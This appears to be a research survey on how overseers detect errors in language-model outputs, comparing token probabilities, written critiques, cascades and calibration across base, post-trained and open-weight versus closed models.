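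To test the idea, they examined the model's activations at the line break after the answer. The model processes this token before it reaches the request for a verdict, yet a probe on the activations predicted the verdict with an AUROC of 0.986. Next, they replaced the model's representation of each answer with an average over other answers, which almost eliminated the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone recovered about 74% of that ability. Deleting only the information at the line break did not reduce the ability, apparently because the last token of the answer also carries that information.

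The experiment makes a separate evaluation plausible, but that evaluation still depends on what the same model has learned. In a follow-up on 1,929 of the questions, Gemma endorsed 59% of its own wrong answers, 31% of plausible wrong answers written by GPT-4o, and 2% of wrong answers from an unrelated domain. This is roughly as expected, since a model's own errors are the wrong answers it was most likely to give.

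Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same overall pattern on TriviaQA. Gemma's low rate of false alarms did not carry over to MNLI, a task in which the model labels one sentence as following from another, contradicting it or being neutral towards it. On the neutral cases, Gemma rejected 66% of its wrong labels but also 45% of its right ones.

### Do combined scores beat the best single score?

If the signals catch different errors, a score that combines them should do better than either alone. Bouchard and Chauhan tested this with a weighted average of several scores, including token probabilities, agreement among repeated answers, and the verdict of a judge that could reply only "correct", "incorrect" or "I am not sure". They tuned the weights on graded answers and tested the average on other answers to the same kind of question.

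Their table uses F1, which combines precision and recall at one threshold:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They treated right answers as the class to find, so precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that the overseer accepts. For answers from Gemini 1.0 Pro, the best score of each kind did as follows:

| Dataset | Token probabilities | Agreement | One-word judge | Weighted average |
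|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| NQ-Open (factual questions) | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| AI2-ARC (school science) | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| PopQA (factual questions) | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| SVAMP (maths) | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

The weighted average beat the best single score on one dataset, GSM8K, tied with it on two and did worse on three. Bouchard and Chauhan describe the combination more favourably, with some justification. It came first or second among all their scores on every dataset, while the best version of each single score varied. People with a new task don't know in advance which score will work, so a method that is rarely far behind is useful even if it is seldom the best.

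The differences on some datasets are smaller than they look. On SVAMP, 70% of the answers were right, so accepting every answer gives an F1 of 0.82, which is better than the judge's 0.60. With such a weak judge, we can conclude little from this experiment about whether a good critic would add to token probabilities. Gemini 1.0 Pro is an old model, and the judge could not work through an answer before replying.

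In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models, including GPT-5.4. They sampled ten or more answers to each question. Their disagreement scores, such as semantic entropy, measure how much the answers differ in meaning, while their token score uses the log probabilities of all the answers.

Disagreement scores can't catch an error that the model repeats in every answer, because semantic entropy is then zero. This happened with 39% to 99% of the questions the model got wrong, depending on the dataset. The token score can still help in these cases. In one example from a finance dataset, the correct answer was "December 15, 2022", and the model's answer differed only in the year. A comparison of overall meaning can easily treat two such dates as the same, but the model may have given the wrong year a low probability.

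On six of the seven datasets, the token score was typically higher for consistent wrong answers than for consistent right ones. But between 21% and 56% of the consistent errors scored lower than the median right answer, so neither signal would flag them.

Pawar and colleagues tried several ways of combining the two. Some multiply a token score by a disagreement score, and others train a classifier on both. For GPT-5.4, the AUROCs were:

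| Dataset | Best disagreement score | Token score | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law questions | 0.538 | 0.721 | 0.714 |
| Ambiguous questions (AmbigQA) | 0.634 | 0.630 | 0.670 |
| Financial summaries | 0.750 | 0.560 | 0.694 |
| Multi-step questions (HotpotQA) | 0.668 | 0.709 | 0.720 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 0.549 | 0.745 | 0.678 |
| Questions on long documents | 0.620 | 0.685 | 0.725 |
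| Handwritten cheques | 0.774 | 0.812 | 0.809 |

Combining the two signals helped on three of the seven datasets. On SQuAD, the best combination was 0.067 below the token score alone. The gains are also uncertain, because the gain on HotpotQA was only 0.011 and the long-document test had only 30 items. The table slightly favours the combinations, because the last column shows the best of seven methods while the token column shows only one.

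A classifier trained on both signals can do worse than one signal alone if the other is mostly noise and there are too few graded answers to learn to ignore it. This could explain the result on SQuAD, where the disagreement scores were close to chance, because each dataset had at most 200 examples. Across all 26 pairings of model and dataset, the combined classifier had or shared the highest AUROC in 11 and was within 0.05 of the best method in 20. As in Bouchard and Chauhan's test, combining the signals was more often a safe choice than a clear improvement.

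The token score for GPT-5.4 was also weaker than it could have been. OpenAI's service returned only the log probability of the chosen token, so the score measured just how much the average log probability varied between answers. In a separate test, increasing the number of candidates per token from one to three raised the average AUROC of the trained classifiers from 0.634 to 0.741 on the finance and law questions but made no difference on SQuAD.

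### Fifty follow-up questions

A single model's replies may contain several useful signals. In *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025) had a model answer a question, then asked it roughly 50 yes/no questions, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?" and "Are you able to explain your answer?", and recorded the probability of "yes" for each. They trained a linear classifier on graded answers to predict errors from these probabilities. The classifier also received the model's confidence before and after answering and, if the answer options were fixed, the probability of each option.

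Sam and colleagues call the method black-box, although it uses token probabilities. The next table compares the AUROC of one confidence question, asked after the answer, with that of the full classifier:

| Dataset | Llama 3 70B, one question | Llama 3 70B, classifier | GPT-4o-mini, one question | GPT-4o-mini, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| SQuAD | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
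| BoolQ | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| WinoGrande | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| HaluEval | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| DHate | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

The gains for Llama are among the largest in this literature, but they nearly disappear on WinoGrande. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, GPT-4o-mini gained nothing from the extra questions, and comparing ten sampled answers did slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.70. The extra questions helped GPT-4o-mini more on reasoning tasks, raising AUROC from 0.55 to 0.73 on GSM8K and from 0.52 to 0.79 on programming problems.

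Part of the gain must come from training, because the classifier was trained on graded answers and the single-question method wasn't. It is also unclear what the classifier learned. When Sam and colleagues replaced the follow-up questions with unrelated text, the result was generally worse but still informative. So the method doesn't depend entirely on the model understanding a question about its answer. The probabilities may partly reveal which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong.

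Results on new data were mixed. A classifier trained on Llama 3 70B's answers to SQuAD had an AUROC of 0.90 on Natural Questions, compared with 0.80 for a single confidence question. When the classifier was trained on Natural Questions and tested on SQuAD, it scored 0.79, compared with 0.78 for the single question.

The method might not require access to probabilities. An overseer could ask each question several times and count how often the model answers yes. In a simulation with GPT-3.5 on HaluEval, this reduced AUROC by less than two points. Repeating the questions would multiply the number of requests, but each reply is a single word.

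### A cascade with 10,000 answers

An overseer can also use the signals one after the other, in an arrangement called a cascade. Token probabilities take almost no extra computation, so the overseer can use them to choose which answers to send to a critic that needs more.

Suppose a model has produced 10,000 answers, of which 500 are wrong. A probability screen passes the 2,000 most doubtful answers to the critic, and these contain 300 of the errors. A score with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.8 can do about this well. The critic flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones:

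- **Cascade:** the critic reads 2,000 answers. It finds 300 × 0.8 = 240 errors and raises 1,700 × 0.1 = 170 false alarms.
- **Critique everything:** the critic reads 10,000 answers. It finds 500 × 0.8 = 400 errors and raises 9,500 × 0.1 = 950 false alarms.

Critiquing every answer takes five times as many critiques as the cascade. The additional 8,000 critiques find 160 more errors, or one for every 50, compared with about one for every eight in the cascade. People who review the flagged answers also waste less time with the cascade, because 59% of its warnings are correct, compared with 30% when the critic reads every answer. If the overseer can run only 2,000 critiques, the screen is clearly worthwhile, because a random 2,000 answers would contain about 100 errors, and the critic would find 80 of them.

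The cascade cannot find the 200 errors that pass the screen, which are the ones the model made with high confidence. For medical advice, 160 avoidable errors may matter far more than the price of 8,000 critiques.

The calculation assumes that the critic is equally good at finding doubtful and confident errors. It might not be. The next table keeps the critic's overall performance at 400 of 500 errors and changes only where its 100 misses fall:

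| Where the critic's misses fall | Found among 300 doubtful errors | Found among 200 confident errors | Found by the cascade | Flagged by at least one signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 240 | 160 | 240 | 460 |
| All among the confident errors | 300 | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| All among the doubtful errors | 200 | 200 | 200 | 500 |

If the critic and the screen tend to miss the same errors, the cascade looks better, because the critic would often have missed the errors that the screen discards. The overseer then catches only 100 fewer errors than by critiquing everything. But both signals miss another 100 errors, so no combination of the two flags can catch them.

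If the critic's misses are all among the doubtful errors, the two signals together catch all 500 errors, but the cascade finds only 200. In that case, the screen removes the errors that the critic is best at finding. The overseer should instead give every answer both scores and review those that look bad on either. With the crude threshold above, the screen alone would send 1,700 right answers to review, so the overseer would need a stricter one.

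The two signals can also raise false alarms on the same answers. A hard question may lower the generator's token probabilities and make the critic more likely to object to a right answer. If the critic flags 20% of the doubtful right answers instead of 10%, the cascade produces 340 false alarms, and only 41% of its warnings are correct.

The experiments point to different rows of the table. Gemma rejected errors it was confident in about as often as errors it was unsure of, which fits the first row, although it caught far fewer than 80% of them. Checkers accepted more wrong solutions from models whose text they assigned higher probabilities. That earlier finding points towards the second row, at least if the screen uses cross-model perplexity. Evidence for the third row is lacking.

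### The experiment that would settle the question

*ACT as Human* had written and probability-based scores for the same labels but compared them mainly as alternatives. A better test would start with several thousand outputs from one open-weight generator, including programs and proofs that researchers can check. An open-weight critic would write a critique of each output, ending with an error estimate. The researchers would also record the generator's perplexity and lowest token probability, and the critic's cross-model perplexity and verdict probability. On half of the outputs, they would fit a simple model:

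ln( P(error) / (1 − P(error)) ) = a + b × critique score + c × probability score

On the other half, they would compare its AUROC with the AUROC of the critique score alone. The difference shows how much the probabilities help an overseer who already has the critique.

Averaging two noisy scores often improves AUROC even if both measure the same thing, so a test that combines the probability score with the critic's error estimate needs a control. The researchers should also replace the probability score with the error estimate from a second critique by the same critic. If the second critique helps as much as the probabilities do, the probabilities only reduce noise, though they take less compute. If the probabilities help more, they contain information that is missing from the written critiques.

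The results should also include the number of errors each signal catches at the same false-alarm rate, with a separate count for the 10% of outputs the generator gave the highest probabilities. These counts would show directly which row of the table is closest to the truth.

The researchers should repeat the test with stronger critics, including the best closed models, while keeping the generator and its probabilities the same. If the benefit of the probabilities shrinks towards zero as the critics improve, the probabilities are mainly a substitute for a good critic. If the benefit persists with the strongest critic available, overseers have a reason to use the probabilities however good their critic is.

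## How training and step-by-step reasoning change the probabilities

Whether token probabilities add anything to a strong critic depends partly on how its training has changed them. In pre-training, a language model learns to give high probability to the token that comes next in a huge collection of writing. If the text asks where the Volga ends, the probability of "The Caspian Sea" is an estimate of how often those words would follow, but an overseer wants to know how likely the claim is to be true.

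### When likely text is likely to be true

For the probability a model gives a claim to match the probability that the claim is true, the answers that people write after such questions must usually be right. If most writers wrongly said that the Volga flows into the Black Sea, an ideal text predictor would assign that answer a high probability. The model must also be well calibrated, and its probability must cover every wording of the claim.

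In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers from a model and grouped them by meaning, so that different wordings counted as the same answer. If "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" make up seven of ten answers, the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets. Base models, which have had only pre-training, were reliably well calibrated by this measure when they answered in a word or a sentence.

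Nobody trains base models to be calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues explain their calibration by the loss that pre-training minimises, which is the average negative log probability of the text that actually came next. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 70% in a group of questions where that answer is right 60% of the time. If all other answers count as one alternative, the model's average loss is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696. Lowering the 70% to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. They assume, plausibly, that pre-training finds the adjustments that are easy to learn.

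A model can easily learn an adjustment only if it can predict its answer before it starts writing. It can do this for questions about capital cities. With a chain of thought, the answer depends on reasoning the model hasn't done yet, and base models that reasoned first were indeed less reliably calibrated. Post-trained models were also less reliably calibrated, whether or not they reasoned first.

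### What post-training rewards

Reinforcement learning has a different optimum. Suppose the model now earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On the same questions, it gives its favourite answer with probability q and otherwise the alternative, which is right 40% of the time:

expected reward = 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

This is highest at q = 1. A model that fully optimised the reward would give its top answer with a probability of 1 and be right 60% of the time.

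Real training stops short of this, but the tendency showed early. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) traces the standard objection to OpenAI's 2023 results for GPT-4: instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback hurt calibration even when accuracy improves. In the same year, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, compared two confidence scores for post-trained chat models. One was the share of ten sampled answers that agreed on the most common answer, and the other was a number the model wrote. On TriviaQA, the results were:

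| Model | Calibration error, sampled | Calibration error, stated | Ranking, sampled | Ranking, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.869 | 0.879 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.950 | 0.937 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.915 | 0.839 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.882 | 0.903 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.865 | 0.793 |

The ranking columns show the average accuracy of the answers left as an overseer discards more and more of the least confident ones, so they aren't AUROCs. Stated confidence was better calibrated than the probabilities for all five models but ranked answers worse for three, so the results only weakly support the common view that it should replace probabilities. Tian and colleagues also had to estimate the probabilities from samples, because many of these services didn't return them.

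Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, read the probabilities directly. They took six open-weight models in both base and post-trained versions and gave them four-option questions from MMLU. In one test, they read the probabilities of the letters A to D immediately after "Answer:". In two others, they proposed each option in turn and recorded the model's verdict probability or its stated percentage. The table shows the calibration error before and after post-training, with the post-trained models in their normal chat format:

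| Model | Answer letter | Verdict probability | Stated percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 → 0.17 | 0.19 → 0.23 | 0.35 → 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 → 0.11 | 0.03 → 0.11 | 0.17 → 0.41 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 → 0.24 | 0.16 → 0.21 | 0.45 → 0.65 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 → 0.14 | 0.13 → 0.19 | 0.40 → 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 → 0.42 | 0.02 → 0.65 | 0.46 → 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 → 0.25 | 0.04 → 0.32 | 0.52 → 0.68 |

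Calibration got worse in every case, by between four points for the small Llama's verdicts and 63 points for the small Gemma's. The Gemma result fits the nearly binary verdicts that *Memory Is a Derivation* found in Gemma. For answer letters, post-training itself worsened calibration by 13 points on average, and the chat format by another three.

Stated percentages did worst here, which seems to contradict Tian and colleagues, but they asked only about the answer the model had chosen. A model that gives 85% to each of four options, one of which is right, is overconfident by 60 points on average, even if it would have chosen the right one.

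Calibration error doesn't measure ranking, so the probabilities may still separate right answers from wrong ones. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) provides more direct evidence. After further reinforcement learning of Llama 3.1 8B, right responses still had higher average probabilities than wrong ones, but the gap shrank. This suggests that the probabilities separate them less well, but AUROC depends on the gap relative to the spread, so the ranking would be just as good if both shrank by the same factor.

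Post-training doesn't have to worsen calibration. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) used the model's own token-level confidence as the reward, which improved calibration on maths and multiple-choice questions without lowering accuracy.

### Two opposite results for Qwen3

Tao and colleagues found the reverse in their 80-model study. Post-trained versions of Qwen3 had lower calibration error and higher AUROC than the base versions. This held across model sizes and for all three of the study's scores, including the one based on token probabilities.

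The two studies used the same model family but measured different probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the probability of one letter before any reasoning. Tao and colleagues averaged the token probabilities over the whole response, including the explanation, and such an average mostly reflects how predictable the text is.

Tao and colleagues' figures for post-trained Qwen3 models suggest that a model's score depends little on its accuracy. The 0.6-billion-parameter model was right 25% of the time and had a calibration error of 58 points. If its score was too high throughout, as seems likely, adding these two figures gives an average score of about 0.83. On the same assumption, the average was 0.95 for the 8-billion-parameter model, which was right 59% of the time, and 0.85 for the 32-billion-parameter model, which was right 70% of the time. Accuracy nearly tripled while the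 score stayed between 0.83 and 0.95. A model can therefore look better calibrated by this measure simply because its accuracy has risen towards a score that is always high. Post-training may have had partly this effect.

The better ranking is harder to explain away, though the prompt may be one reason for it. The prompt demanded a strict format that base models haven't been trained to follow, so their responses may have contained more odd text, which would add noise to the average. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues didn't report AUROC, so their results don't contradict the better ranking. The two studies are compatible if post-training makes an answer letter's probability too extreme but makes whole responses more orderly. Extreme probabilities matter more to an overseer who needs a realistic estimate of the chance of error than to one who only needs a ranking.

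### Why a verdict after reasoning is close to 0 or 1

Suppose a critic checks a solution in writing, and 70% of the critiques it might write find an error. After such a critique, it gives "yes, it is wrong" a probability of 0.99, and after any other critique 0.01. Averaged over all the critiques r that it could write, the verdict probability is:

P(yes) = Σ P(r) × P(yes | r) = 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.70

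But the critic writes only one critique, so the overseer sees a probability of error of either 0.99 or 0.01. For a second solution, 95% of possible critiques might find an error. That solution should rank as more suspicious than the first, but it will usually get the same 0.99. This happens because the uncertainty is about which critique the critic will write, and the critic has already written one by the time it gives a verdict.

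An overseer can estimate the average by requesting several critiques and counting the verdicts. This takes more computation but needs only text, so it also works with closed models.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured this loss of gradation. Judge models rated pairs of responses, with or without first writing a brief explanation, and had to favour the response that people preferred. The spread is the standard deviation of the judge's probabilities over the possible ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1. An even split between the two extreme ratings would have a spread of 0.5. The accuracies use the probability-weighted average rating, and all figures are for the benchmark RewardBench:

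| Judge and task | Spread with reasoning | Spread without | Accuracy with reasoning | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, rates each response separately | 0.039 | 0.103 | 87.4% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o, rates both together | 0.042 | 0.066 | 87.1% | 87.6% |
| GPT-4o, picks the better one | 0.002 | 0.065 | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rates each response separately | 0.060 | 0.101 | 72.7% | 79.3% |
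| Llama 3.1 8B, rates both together | 0.054 | 0.106 | 72.1% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, picks the better one | 0.215 | 0.318 | 74.2% | 68.6% |

Reasoning reduced the spread of the probabilities in every case, almost to zero when GPT-4o picked the better response. Accuracy was usually higher without reasoning, but the small Llama model was more accurate with it when choosing directly between two responses.

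Whether asking GPT-4o to reason improved its judgments also depended on access to its token probabilities. Wang, Zhang and Choi had it rate each response separately. When they used only its most likely rating, which an overseer could read from the text, reasoning raised accuracy from 84.0% to 85.1%. When they used the probabilities, reasoning lowered accuracy slightly, from 88.0% to 87.4%.

This may not hold for harder problems. The explanations were brief, the judges were not reasoning models, and choosing the better of two responses is often easier than finding a mistake in a proof. In Gorbett and Jana's maths test, Qwen-7B detected errors far better after working through the problem, and an immediate verdict would not make up that difference, however finely it was graded.

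A judge that answers without reasoning first can still put nearly all its probability on one verdict. In *Cherry-pick Override*, a judge replied with a single letter for one of four verdicts. The three letters it didn't choose had log probabilities between −24 and −30, which means each had a probability below one in ten billion. The most likely alternatives to the chosen letter were punctuation marks and fragments of text, so a list of top candidates would not have included the other verdicts.

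Some of the lost information remains in the model's activations. *Auditing the Judge* trained a probe on a critic's activations at the point where the critic gives its verdict. Across three open-weight models and two datasets of maths problems, an overseer with time to review 5% of the answers would catch between 1 and 23 percentage points more of the errors using the probe than using the verdict probability. The probe had the advantage of training on graded answers, and it did worse on the dataset it wasn't trained on, where the set-up also differed in other ways.

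### Errors in long reasoning

Perplexity can hide an error even in a short answer, and long reasoning makes this much worse. Suppose a generator writes 4,000 tokens with an average negative log probability of 0.1, and one of them is a wrong number that it gave a probability of 0.05. That token's negative log probability is 3.0, so it adds 3.0 / 4,000 = 0.00075 to the average, which raises perplexity from 1.105 to 1.106.

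Scoring a solution by its least probable token instead doesn't help much. If one harmless token in a thousand, such as an unusual adverb, is as improbable as the wrong number, 98% of correct solutions of this length contain at least one such token.

In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) studied whether some parts of the reasoning are more informative than others. At each token, they measured entropy, the gap between the top two candidates and three similar quantities. They then trained small classifiers to predict wrong answers from the mean and maximum of these measures, taken over either the opening 128 to 2,048 tokens or the whole text. They tested models including Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and GPT-4o on maths, science and programming tasks.

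In 14 of 23 combinations of model and task, an early portion of the text predicted failure better than the whole text. Thoria and colleagues call this pattern "committed failure", in which the model settles on a wrong approach early and the later tokens, which follow from that approach, dilute the signal. In the other nine combinations, the signal kept getting stronger until the end, a pattern they call "persistent uncertainty".

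The evidence for two distinct kinds of failure is weaker than it looks. Thoria and colleagues classified 14 cases as committed because they showed a gain from stopping early, then counted the gain in all 14 as a successful prediction, though the classification guaranteed it. Picking the best of several early portions also tends to produce a gain by luck. The pooled gain was only 0.013 in PR-AUC, a measure like AUROC that uses precision and recall, and for which the score from random guessing equals the share of wrong answers.

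The comparison between token signals and repeated answers matters more to an overseer. On graduate-level science questions, token signals from one response had a PR-AUC of about 0.42, while agreement among 15 responses had a PR-AUC of about 0.78. Adding token signals to agreement raised PR-AUC by 0.026 to 0.045 for the three models tested, but each gain was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

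Reasoning can also move uncertainty from the answer into the text before it. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) studied models that reason about images before answering yes or no. Among the "yes" answers, entropy at the answer had an AUROC of 0.43 for detecting errors, while entropy during the reasoning reached 0.79. The 0.43 is partly an artefact of pooling two benchmarks, since the separate values were 0.49 and 0.66. Entropy during the reasoning was still more informative on both. But the length of the reasoning did almost as well, at 0.78. Mallappa found the same difficulty with maths solutions. An overseer of a closed model could use length without probabilities if the service discloses the number of reasoning tokens.

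### Which models and tasks leave the probabilities informative

Token probabilities work best for a short answer with one natural wording, from a model that hasn't reasoned first. If the overseer needs calibrated probabilities, a base model is the safest source. Makers of open-weight models often publish the base version too, and an overseer can use it to score text that a different model generated. Post-trained models vary by family. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' test, Llama 3.1 70B kept usable verdict probabilities, but Gemma 3 didn't.

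When a critic gives its verdict or rating immediately, the probabilities are more graded than when it reasons first, so immediate answers suit judgements that need little work. OpenAI's newer models also return log probabilities only with reasoning switched off. When the critic has to calculate or trace a program, the reasoning is probably worth the loss of gradation.

The subject is a less reliable guide. Tao and colleagues found AUROC more than 10% higher in maths, physics, biology and health than in law, history, philosophy and psychology. But in Gorbett and Jana's experiments, the generator's perplexity did worse at detecting errors on school maths than on trivia. Their maths questions required written solutions, and their models were much smaller than Tao's, so solution length and model size may matter more than subject.

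### Why stated confidence is too high

Post-training does little to reward models for expressing uncertainty. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* points out that most benchmarks score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found another cause, which they call ownership bias. They showed post-trained models identical answers, either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. When the answer was presented as the model's own, the model's probability for the verdict "correct" was 16 points higher on average, its stated percentage 18 points higher, and its rating on a verbal scale 27 points higher. The simple remedy is to paste the answer into a new message as if the user had written it. A critic that checks another model's output normally receives it this way, so the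 bias mostly affects models that check themselves within one conversation.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the source of overconfidence inside two models with 3 billion parameters. They replaced a model's wrong answer with the right one and traced which components changed the confidence it then stated. A small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, accounted for most of the inflated confidence. When they replaced the output of the top ten components in Llama with fixed averages, the model's calibration error on one dataset fell from 0.57 to 0.02.

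That result is impressive, but fixed averages may make the model state a similar low number each time. On questions it usually gets wrong, those numbers would look well calibrated without helping an overseer choose which answers to check. Zhao and colleagues measured calibration and squared error, neither of which isolates how well the numbers rank correct answers above incorrect ones.

Reasoning models have the same problem. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per maths question from three of them. Fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 0.5, and wrong answers had high confidence too. They then trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for both accuracy and calibration. With z = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c for the stated confidence:

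reward = z − (c − z)²

Calibration error fell, but AUROC didn't improve. The model learned a more realistic overall level of confidence without learning which answers deserved less.

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model already writes. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right. The average squared-error penalty is 0.63 for stating 0.95 and 0.21 for stating 0.30, a difference of 0.42. If the model writes 0.30 only once in a thousand responses and 0.95 otherwise, the push towards 0.30 is about 0.001 × 0.999 × 0.42 = 0.0004. If it wrote each half the time, the push would be about 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.42 = 0.11, or roughly 250 times as strong.

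Wang, Luo and colleagues therefore add a stage of supervised training beforehand, with examples spread evenly over the confidence scale. The target confidence for each response is halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's own score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model solves a problem 40% of the time, a right solution gets a target of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.2. Across 16 benchmarks and five reinforcement-learning methods, adding this stage improved calibration and AUROC while accuracy stayed about the same.

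## Why open-weight models may be weaker critics

An overseer who wants all of a critic's token probabilities needs an open-weight model, which may be a weaker critic. In *ACT as Human*, closed models were the better critics on most of the six datasets, although VQA-RAD was close to a tie. Benchmarks since 2024 show a similar gap in other kinds of checking, and some contain clues to its causes.

### Four comparisons since 2024

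In *CriticEval*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked models to criticise answers to nine kinds of task, from translation to programming, and had GPT-4 grade the critiques from 1 to 10. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave critics 3,400 worked solutions to maths problems and asked for the first wrong step, if there was one. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to harder, olympiad-level problems. Mathematicians had marked each of the 1,860 steps right or wrong. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-weight models, includes the newest comparison, a test of finding known issues in papers.

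| Task | Leading open-weight critic | Leading closed critic |
|---|---|---|
| Written feedback on nine tasks (1 to 10) | 6.0 (InternLM2-20B) | 7.8 (GPT-4-turbo) |
| First wrong step in a maths solution (0 to 100) | 71.5 (QwQ-32B-Preview) | 87.9 (o1-mini) |
| Every step of an olympiad solution (0 to 100) | 74.6 (gpt-oss-120B) | 85.8 (GPT-5) |
| Known issues in papers (share found) | 51.5% (GLM-5.3) | 77.4% (GPT-6 Astra) |

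The two maths scores combine a critic's accuracy on right items, a, with its accuracy on wrong ones, b:

score = 2ab / (a + b)

This formula gives a low score to critics that return the same verdict on nearly everything. On the olympiad solutions, the results for Llama 3.3 70B imply that it accepted about 98% of right steps but rejected only 10% of wrong ones. The two rates average 54%, slightly better than guessing, but the formula gives a score of 18.

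A closed model was ahead by a wide margin in all four tests. The tests use different scales, so they can't show whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

### Unequal test conditions

Some of these margins depend on how the researchers ran the test. In Lan and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 compared each critique with a reference that GPT-4-turbo had drafted and people had revised, which probably favoured GPT-4-turbo. Its lead was much smaller when the critics rated the answers numerically. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.64 with human ratings, compared with 0.59 for InternLM2-20B. Even that lead may partly reflect the human raters' use of GPT-4-turbo as an assistant.

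Zheng and colleagues gave open-weight models an advantage by taking a majority vote over eight critiques from each, while using a single critique from each closed model. QwQ-32B-Preview scored 71.5 and GPT-4o 61.9 under these conditions, so it is safer to conclude that QwQ matched GPT-4o than that it was better. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini still led QwQ by 16 points with a single critique. Its lead grew from 5 points on school maths to 29 on olympiad problems.

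Pandit and colleagues tested models under more even conditions, with every reasoning model at its highest reasoning setting and all models limited to 32,000 tokens. The best open-weight critic, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, roughly matched the company's closed o3. At finding only the first wrong step, gpt-oss-120B came second among 29 critics, scoring 60.6 to GPT-5's 69.7. Most other open-weight models were much weaker at judging every step, with Qwen3-235B scoring 64.0, DeepSeek-R1 62.3 and Kimi K2 42.8.

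In *K2-Horizon*, GPT-6 Astra and the open-weight models also ran at their highest reasoning settings. The six open-weight models together found 526 distinct issues, while Astra alone found 555. These figures measure recall, so they don't include false alarms. Astra and GLM-5.3 were much closer on serious issues, of which Astra found 45 out of 47 and GLM-5.3 found 42. Of the remaining issues, Astra found about 76% and GLM-5.3 about 49%. An overseer who mainly cares about serious errors would therefore lose less by using GLM-5.3 than the overall scores suggest.

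### Confidence in a click

Closed models also seem better at stating how likely their actions are to be wrong. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) gave models a screenshot and an instruction, and each model chose where to click and stated its confidence. The mean AUROC of that confidence was 0.539 for open-weight models specialised in using computers, 0.597 for general open-weight models and 0.684 for closed models.

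The average for closed models combines very different scores. Across the four datasets, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.82, GPT-5.4 0.67 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.55, which is below the average for general open-weight models. Gemini's highest score, 0.966, came from a dataset on which it clicked correctly only 45% of the time, while every open-weight model did so at least 88% of the time. Gemini's mistakes there may have been unusually easy to recognise.

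The open-weight models were also small. Three had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the fourth was a compressed version of a 72-billion-parameter model. Kumar and colleagues suggest that differences in capability and instruction tuning may contribute to the gap, but they don't claim to have identified the cause. Their results provide little evidence of how well the best open-weight models would do.

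### Where open-weight models lead

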